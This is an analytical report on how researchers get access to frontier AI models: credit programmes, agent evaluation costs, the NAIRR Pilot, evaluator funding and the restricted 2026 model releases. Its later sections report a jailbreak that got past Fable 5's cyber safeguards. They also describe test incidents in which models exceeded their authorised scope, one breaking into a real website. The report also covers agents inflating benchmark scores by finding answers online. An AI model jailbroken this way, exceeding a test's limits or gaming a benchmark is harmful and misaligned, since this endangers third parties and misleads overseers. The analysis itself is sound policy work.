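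Anthropic's best argument is that rejected applicants can buy credits and start immediately. Rejection costs them money but doesn't ban the study, and a researcher with a grant from elsewhere may hardly notice. The argument doesn't work for a student with no budget, or for things that nobody can buy, such as an exemption from the usage policy or access to an unreleased model. In those last cases, the company decides which studies can happen by choosing whom to admit, so it has more reason to explain its choices.

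Cost doesn't seem to be a strong reason for keeping the credit programmes so small. Giving 1,000 researchers $1,000 each in credits every month would cost $12 million a year at list prices, and the computing itself would cost the company less. OpenAI has committed more than 20 times that amount to outside science through 2027. Reading applications takes staff time, but a company could check that applicants were genuine and then choose among them by lottery. That would require less reading and prevent the company from favouring a topic. It would also fund some weak projects, but that seems tolerable at $1,000 each.

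### Measuring what happens after the award

Companies announce how many seats or dollars they have given away, which doesn't tell anyone how much research followed. Lavinda proposes that they also report:

- the first-use rate, meaning the share of awards that lead to any substantive use;
- the time to first use, as a median and a distribution, counted from the award and kept separate from the time spent reviewing applications;
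- whether the recipient's institution has cleared the work, has a decision pending, requires no clearance or has left the matter unresolved;
- whether the project is still active after a fixed period, such as 90 days;
- who is responsible for the people added to an account, for limits on data and for running the workspace.

Developers could produce most of the first, second and fourth figures from account records. Anthropic already needs to know which groups have been inactive for 90 days. But use is an imperfect measure, because a lab that drafts emails with Claude looks as active as one that runs experiments. For grants to study the models themselves, a list of the resulting publications would be more informative and would let outsiders see how many criticised the company.

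Developers' records don't show whether recipients have institutional clearance, so developers would have to ask them. Universities could make the question easier to answer by publishing where to send a request, who decides, what evidence they need, which data they allow, how long a reply should take and how to appeal. If Anthropic asked every group on its scientists' plan one question about clearance after 90 days, the answers would show whether Lavinda's wait was unusual.

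## The NAIRR Pilot and the cost of studying large models

A researcher who has an account, a lawful plan and her university's clearance can still run out of money before she finishes the study. A $1,000 credit award pays for even fewer tests of agents than question-and-answer tests. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, running code, searching the web and correcting their own mistakes. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or do scientific research requires running it as an agent.

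### What one agent test costs

Agents are expensive partly because the model keeps no memory between requests, so the software usually resends the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that history, the first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and so on. After 41 steps the history is 82,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 1.7 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that figure.

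MLE-bench, a test that OpenAI built from 75 machine-learning competitions, is on about this scale. One run through all 75 tasks used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a review of published evaluation costs from Hugging Face, a site best known for hosting open-weight models. Each task also needed a graphics processor (GPU) for 24 hours because the agent trains its own models. The table uses the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Hugging Face's rental rate for the GPUs.

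| Item | One run | Eight runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input, 127.5 million tokens at $8 per million | $1,020 | $8,160 |
| Output, 15 million tokens at $40 per million | $600 | $4,800 |
| 1,800 GPU-hours at $1.50 | $2,700 | $21,600 |
| Total | $4,320 | $34,560 |
| Total if 90% of the input gets the discount for repeated text | $3,448 | $27,583 |

The repeats are needed because a single run is a poor guide to an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, a customer service test, success can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The 25% result therefore means that it solves some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, and a single run can't distinguish between them.

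A $1,000 award doesn't cover the tokens for one run at full price. With the discount, it covers the tokens but not the GPUs. Google's largest research credit for an academic, $5,000, would pay for one complete run. OpenAI awarded larger grants in August 2026, giving 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI a total of $1 million plus another $1 million in API credits, as Brett Pollak reported in a newsletter. The average of about $143,000, credits included, would pay for four of the eight-run studies, but OpenAI funded fewer than one in 28 of the more than 400 proposals.

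The token counts in this example come from o1-preview, a 2024 model, and a newer model might take more or fewer steps. The total still looks about right, because the token cost of $21.60 per task is similar to a figure for a newer model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, gives an average of $27.10 per attempt for GPT-6 Astra on another long test.

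### Bills that researchers have published

Evaluations have cost from a few dollars to tens of thousands. The figures below come from the works already named, as well as from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* and from *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of how well agents write research reports.

| Evaluation | What the money bought | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRBench Pro | 144 reports by Claude Opus 5, before grading | $261 |
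| GAIA, a test of general assistants | One agent, in the most expensive setup | $2,829 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra on nine tests | $3,013 |
| LIBERO-10, a robotics test | Six models at three levels of reasoning effort | $4,936 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests, one run each | About $40,000 |

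Many groups could afford one of the cheaper runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. Comparisons and repeats make studies expensive. Eight runs of the whole leaderboard would cost about $320,000, and eight runs of PaperBench about $76,000 for a single agent. Because many groups could not afford the full PaperBench, OpenAI made a cheaper version that skips running the code.

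Cost has weakened at least one study. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examined whether agents inflate their scores by finding test questions and answers online. Because of the expense, the researchers gave commercial agents only 200 questions, which cost $200 for Google's Gemini alone. They ran the full analysis mainly on Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight agent from Alibaba that also let them see each search. With 200 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The sample was large enough to check whether the problem extended beyond one agent, but not to measure small differences between products.

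Falling prices only partly help. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running a model of a given ability was getting cheaper while the overall cost of benchmarking was rising. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, at about 15% of the cost per task. Researchers can therefore save a great deal by waiting a few months, unless they need to study the newest model, for example to warn the public about it.

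Researchers can also shorten the tests. For ordinary question sets, they can often cut the computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, Hugging Face found reductions by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Safety researchers may have a harder job than ranking models, such as finding a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, which a shorter test is likely to miss. Sharing full transcripts would partly help, because the next team could search them for rare failures instead of paying to run the same test again.

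### What the NAIRR Pilot supplies

Public funding is the obvious remedy, and the largest American attempt to provide it as resources rather than cash is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it in January 2024 as a two-year trial. According to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, the pilot pooled federal supercomputers, credits for commercial cloud services, datasets and pre-trained models.

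By autumn 2025, 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners were contributing to the pilot, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. The Department of Energy promised time on its Summit supercomputer and agreed to lead a secure branch of the pilot with the National Institutes of Health. The Defense and Veterans Affairs departments mainly offered expertise. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software at the launch, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

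Most of this helps people who want to train models or run open-weight ones. OpenAI's credits are the most directly relevant to closed models. At today's prices, $1 million would cover the tokens for about 77 of the eight-run studies. That is useful but small for a whole country, and the money for GPUs would have to come from elsewhere. One advantage of the pilot over a developer's own credit programme is that researchers apply to a public scheme, not to the company whose model they want to test.

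NSF reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, up from about 400 teams a year earlier. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's figure of about 900 includes educators as well as research teams (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Neither announcement gives the number of applications or the size of a typical allocation. NSF says the pilot has shown the demand for a national resource, but 800 projects could be most of the applicants or a small fraction of them. The total would also mean something very different if the typical project received a few hundred dollars' worth of computing rather than a few hundred thousand.

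It is also unclear how many of the projects studied AI models themselves. The successes that CPS-VO lists are in agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education, although NAIRR's official goals include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy. A drug discovery project and a study of Claude's safeguards would each count as one project in the total.

### A permanent office without a permanent budget for computing

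The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026). In *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF had already asked for proposals to run a successor, but the deadline was 4 February 2026, after the pilot's planned end. NSF announced on 1 September that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won. It will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years.

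The new centre will build a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the computing. Researchers can request resources in a monthly cycle, according to Granted, while OpenAI reviews credit applications quarterly. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the call, says the $35 million award supports management and coordination, not research or the purchase of infrastructure, so it pays for none of the computing itself.

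The award comes to $7 million a year. In 2023, the federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $430 million a year. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million* noted that Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale version when NSF issued its call. The computing available to researchers therefore still depends heavily on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. NSF now has a lasting way to distribute resources, but a company could still reduce its contribution when its own customers want the chips.

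Britain paid for the machines directly. The largest in its AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and came fully into service in July 2025. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. In California, a 2025 law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by 1 January 2027, but the work depends on the legislature providing money. Public supercomputers help this kind of research mainly by letting people run open-weight models. They don't give anyone a closed model's weights or cover its API bills.

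### Open-weight models as a substitute

Some would reply that researchers don't need closed models. An open-weight model changes only if its user changes it, and nobody can suspend the user's account. Researchers can read every activation and train the model further however they like. Open weights are better than any commercial API for interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, and for most research on how training alters behaviour.

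But somebody has to supply the hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible, and its main example is cost. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At full precision, which takes two bytes per weight, it needs at least 11 Nvidia H100 chips, or 12 for the longest inputs. At about $25,000 each, 12 chips cost $300,000, not including the servers. Storing each weight in one byte cuts this to eight chips and $200,000, but may reduce quality.

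Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, takes more memory than running the model. For the same Llama model, it takes 3.25 terabytes, which would fill 41 H100s at a cost of about $1 million. Cheaper methods that adjust only a small number of added weights are good enough for many experiments, though Solaiman and colleagues warn that they can reduce performance.

The largest open-weight models have since grown. Qwen 3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026 with a promise to publish the weights a week later, has 2.4 trillion weights, according to Azumo's *Anthropic Adds $71B and 164 Outages*. It uses only 95 billion of them for each token, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. Solaiman and colleagues allow about 20% extra memory for running a model. At one byte per weight, Qwen 3.8-Max would then need 21 of Nvidia's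 larger H200 chips, which would cost about $670,000 at early 2025 prices.

Few academics need to buy the chips, however. Renting 12 H100s for a week costs about $5,000 at the hourly rate of $2.50 per chip that Hugging Face assumes. A modest grant could pay for a short interpretability study of Llama 3.1 405B at that price. Many such studies can use smaller models, and a model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer.

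A researcher who needs only a model's outputs can pay a hosting company by the token. At its release, Qwen 3.8-Max cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so the tokens for one run of the MLE-bench example would cost $345 instead of $1,620. The whole run would still cost $3,045, only 30% less, because the agent needs the same number of GPU-hours for its experiments. The researcher would also lose the main advantage of open weights, since hosting services normally return text but not activations.

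Even a specialist organisation may need more than public weights for the most demanding safety work. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the big laboratories. The reviewers got OpenAI to change its method, but their conclusions rested on experiments run by OpenAI, which had an interest in releasing the models.

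Researchers also can't use open-weight models to answer questions about a particular closed product. If a journalist wants to know whether ChatGPT's filters stop a teenager from getting advice on self-harm, testing Qwen won't help, because Qwen has different training and none of OpenAI's filters. Testing an open-weight model also won't reveal a hidden instruction in a closed product or an unannounced change to it.

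The newest capabilities are out of reach too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best closed model at 58 on its revised index of general ability and the best model from an open-weight developer, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released its weights. The gap was only three points on the previous version of the index, whose more public tests may have overstated the ability of open-weight models. The firm now draws most of its tests from private data, so the wider gap doesn't show that open-weight models suddenly fell behind. Either way, an evaluator who finds that Kimi can't complete a certain cyberattack learns little about whether Claude can.

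The study of search contamination suggests that researchers would do well to develop a method on an open-weight model, where runs are cheaper and they can see what is going on, then spend their limited budget on checking whether the result holds for closed models. This works best for flaws that many models share, because researchers would never think to look for a flaw that only one company's model has.

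### Who pays the evaluators

External evaluators face similar costs, and deciding who should pay them is harder. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, API credits or both. Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. That rule prevents the company from directly rewarding favorable findings, but it doesn't remove the worry that an evaluator who embarrasses the company won't get the next contract.

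An organisation with other supporters can refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, does not accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that Miles Brundage leads, refuses cash from these companies and their executives but accepts API credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The distinction is reasonable because credits can't pay salaries, but they are worth a lot to an evaluator, and a company can stop giving them.

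The largest sums now come from a commercial partnership. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, meaning that Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. If they do, each will spend about $200 million a year, nearly 30 times the annual budget of the NAIRR Operations Center. The money would cover both evaluating models and building the capacity to do so.

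Anthropic will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better and said it was paying because neither existed yet. Accenture has a second financial interest. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants use and recommend to clients.

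A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a standard for independence under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it meets this standard better than a small nonprofit would. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, and missing something serious could damage its reputation. But the executives who run the joint business may depend on Anthropic much more than the firm as a whole does.

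Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. That system relies on an outside body that accredits auditors and can punish them, and AI evaluation has no equivalent. Anthropic itself says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The lack of standards seems a bigger weakness than the payment, because without them it is hard to show that an evaluator was too lenient with a client.

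Nonprofit evaluators face a different criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing, belong to one network that grew with money from effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its funding into work on catastrophic risks from AI. People also move between these organisations and the AI companies. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also reports attacks on evaluators over their ties to the movement.

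A shared background is weaker evidence of bias than a contract, and the two would probably bias results in different directions. A developer that pays for a test has reason to hope for a reassuring answer, whereas a donor who fears catastrophe may expect an alarming one. Donors are more likely to influence which subjects are studied. Evaluators who rely on them may study biological weapons and loss of control thoroughly and leave discrimination or bad medical advice to academics with $1,000 in credits. Developers' grants can fill some of these gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic launched a $5 million programme for independent research, with the resulting tests open to everyone, but it chose the subject, which was how AI affects users' wellbeing.

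### Money that the developer does not control

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers pay for audits without choosing the auditor. They would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. An auditor could then publish a harsh report and still expect more work. But the fees would be optional, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit. Assignment would also make little difference at first, because so few organisations can do this work that the clearinghouse might have only two or three to choose from.

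A compulsory levy would deal with the first problem, but it would need a law that sets which companies owe it and how much. Brundage has raised the idea of a joint industry fund. The companies could set that up without waiting for Congress, but they would need to give up control over how it spends the money. Otherwise, an evaluator would have to please several companies instead of one.

Public grants would be the most independent of the developers, though not free from pressure. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and a government may favour its own questions. Grants would still suit academics better than a clearinghouse limited to formal audits, because a researcher could propose a question that no company or agency had thought of. The sums need not be large. $20 million, a tenth of what Anthropic expects to invest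 each year, would pay for nearly 580 studies the size of the eight-run example.

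## The restricted releases of 2026

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government limited who could use several of the strongest AI models. The main concern was that new models had become very good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Researchers with funding and permission for a study still could not run it if it required one of the restricted models.

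### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic wanted software maintainers to fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and it didn't yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous uses.

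Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. Its launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

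None of the launch partners was a university, and Anthropic chose participants to repair software, not to study the model. An academic who wanted to know whether Mythos deceived its users had no obvious way to get access to the model and had to rely on what Anthropic and its chosen evaluators published.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the security claims. Anthropic described three flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document that don't reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without helping attackers now, but outsiders can't use the hashes to learn how often Mythos fails or whether a weaker model could have found the same flaws.

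When Anthropic expanded the project, roughly 200 organisations had access. The company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such capabilities.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Developers and the government would choose the partners together. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Lawfare reported a concern that voluntary review could still turn into licensing.

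A week later, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

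The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the Commerce Department had most likely used a 2018 export control law. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one against all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

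The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

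On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

The immediate loss to academics was small. They went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks, but it had been out for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A lasting nationality rule would have done much more damage. University laboratories in the United States employ many foreign doctoral students and postdocs. If Anthropic had found a way to check nationality and reopened the models to Americans only, those laboratories would have had to exclude some of their members or give up the models. Universities abroad would have lost almost all access.

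In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A university might have struggled to design such controls without the text of the directive. US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but the university could not tell whether the directive did too.

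### About 20 customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It also said that the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and did not reach the company's highest threshold for cyber risk.

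O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, put the number of approved customers at roughly 20. OpenAI had not named any of them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they included a university. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared a broad launch. Most researchers therefore waited at least 12 days. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, doubts that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

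The government's role soon extended to the selective programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a July CNBC report that the administration was deciding who could join Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about the framework. Without the text, a university that wants early access to a restricted model can't find out how to qualify as a trusted partner.

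### The UK institute's early access

Britain's AI Security Institute usually tests major models before release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, as did the US government. This arrangement broke down in September.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that the government had this policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives the more specific aim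 of making sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies did not object, and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. Kelly counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

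By the time Politico's story appeared, the institute could buy access to Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models like any other customer. But it could no longer find weaknesses before launch, when the developer could still fix them without exposing the public, and a public account would not have given it a model with reduced mitigations. The institute could not buy even public access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic never sold that model to the public.

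On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access, though nothing in the report suggests they have to. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished framework left unclear.

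### Verified access for cyber and biology research

By autumn, researchers in two fields had better ways to apply for restricted capabilities. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three and extended the programme to Mythos models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*). OpenAI has similar programmes.

| Programme | Who may apply | What they can get |
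| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with adjusted safeguards |
| Cyber Verification Program, Red Team and Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations using the API or the enterprise product | The same models, with safeguards adjusted to the tier |
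| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life sciences researchers | Advanced biology capabilities, including those of Mythos 5.2 |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified developers and security teams | More help with security work |
| Trusted access for life sciences (OpenAI) | People with a verifiable identity, affiliation and biology research purpose | Biology capabilities that need extra checks |

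For security researchers, this is a large improvement. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos to large organisations and invited open-source maintainers to apply. Independent researchers can now apply too, although they must still follow Anthropic's full usage policy. OpenAI moved towards wider access before Anthropic did. Neowin contrasted Anthropic's short list for Mythos with OpenAI's decision to open a security-focused model to thousands of developers. However, OpenAI initially limited its more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber to people defending critical infrastructure.

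Biologists waited longer for access. When Anthropic opened its free seats for scientists in August, it limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. At the time, Anthropic was enrolling the first participants in a separate programme it was setting up with the US government. Life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 by the time Anthropic released it. OpenAI's biology programme remains difficult to join without an institution, since OpenAI requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

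None of these programmes is meant for researchers who test the model itself, for example to find out whether Mythos lies to its users. They can often use Fable, the public version, instead. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and they scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Fable is probably good enough for a study of political bias or everyday honesty, but researchers can't use it to see how the model behaves on requests that Fable's filters block.

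Privacy rules could still exclude some groups that qualify. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It plans to let customers store the data on their own systems. Until that option is ready, a laboratory whose university forbids outside storage of sensitive records may be unable to use those records with Mythos.

### The security case

The best argument for restricting these models is that maintainers need a head start over attackers. A maintainer who learns of a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get millions of users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has left open. If both get a powerful new model on the same day, the attacker may exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A few months' head start lets maintainers repair the worst flaws first, even if everyone eventually gets the model. Mythos Preview had found thousands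 of flaws, so maintainers needed that time.

Safeguards on a public model can't fully replace a head start. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works across a wide range of attacks. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for such jailbreaks, and still planned for new ones to be found afterwards. A government that hears of a jailbreak three days after a launch can't immediately tell how wide a range of attacks it enables. The first demonstration may be harmless because the people who made it stopped there. Officials may also have evidence that they can't publish without teaching others the method.

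Outside testing also carries risks. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two recent cases in which models exceeded the limits of cybersecurity tests. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute turned off a model's cyber filters and deliberately allowed internet access, so that the model could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute did not explicitly tell the models how they could use that access. It later found 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory exceeded the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

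In the other case, the testing company Irregular had meant to keep its exercise off the internet, but a configuration error connected it. A model then broke into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. The model appears to have misidentified the site as part of the exercise.

Both organisations test models professionally. A university group that ran the same model without filters could make the same mistakes and might take longer to notice. This is a strong reason to give models with reduced safeguards only to groups that can contain them. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its rules for outside testers, covering how it identifies risky tests, when it agrees to lower safeguards or allow internet access, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, but a government institute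 could still meet stricter requirements on these points more easily than a small laboratory could.

The August incidents give weaker support for limiting ordinary research access. The models were running with lowered safeguards, at organisations that their developers had already approved. Neither a short customer list for GPT-5.6 nor a nationality rule for Fable would have prevented the incidents. A linguist who asks Fable to judge sentences creates none of this risk.

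### Whether narrower measures would have worked

Anthropic had good reason not to release Mythos Preview publicly in April. The capability was new, and the safeguards that later made Fable possible did not exist. In the month before Fable's launch, the company doubled the team working on them by transferring staff. Even so, Anthropic could have given a dozen university groups access to Mythos Preview along with the first 50 or so organisations, while keeping the model on its own servers and logging every request. Each new account would have added some risk of theft or misuse, but little compared with the risk the company had already accepted. Some of those groups could have checked claims about the model that the public had to take on trust.

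The June directive is much harder to defend on the public evidence. The central question is whether the jailbreak gave anyone an ability they couldn't get elsewhere, and Anthropic's comparison indicates that it did not. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back online, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government may still have known more than it disclosed, and even the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the government's action may have been legitimate.

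If weaker models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable protected very little. The August framework has a related gap, because it leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An attacker can download one of those and remove its safeguards. The objection about weaker models doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Restricting Mythos while leaving Fable online would therefore have been more reasonable. The government briefly did the reverse when it let some organisations return to Mythos on 26 June while Fable stayed off.

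A technical fix was also available. Anthropic had a new filter ready in under three weeks. Until then, Anthropic could have sent every request about software security to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, where it already sends requests that the filter blocks. This would have frustrated programmers, and some disguised requests would have got through, because the Amazon technique made a search for flaws look like routine code repair. But researchers in other fields would have kept their access.

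Nationality was a poor way to decide who posed a risk. The directive would have allowed an American criminal to use Fable but not a French postdoc in Boston. Commerce presumably relied on nationality because export law governs transfers to foreigners. Checks on a user's identity, institution and purpose, like those in the October programmes, assess risk more directly.

Anthropic has proposed a way to match the response to the jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

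- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A developer could respond to a low score by adding a filter and reserve suspension for a jailbreak that enabled a wide range of attacks. But the companies drafting the scale would also be selling the models it is used to assess, so a government would need to do its own scoring.

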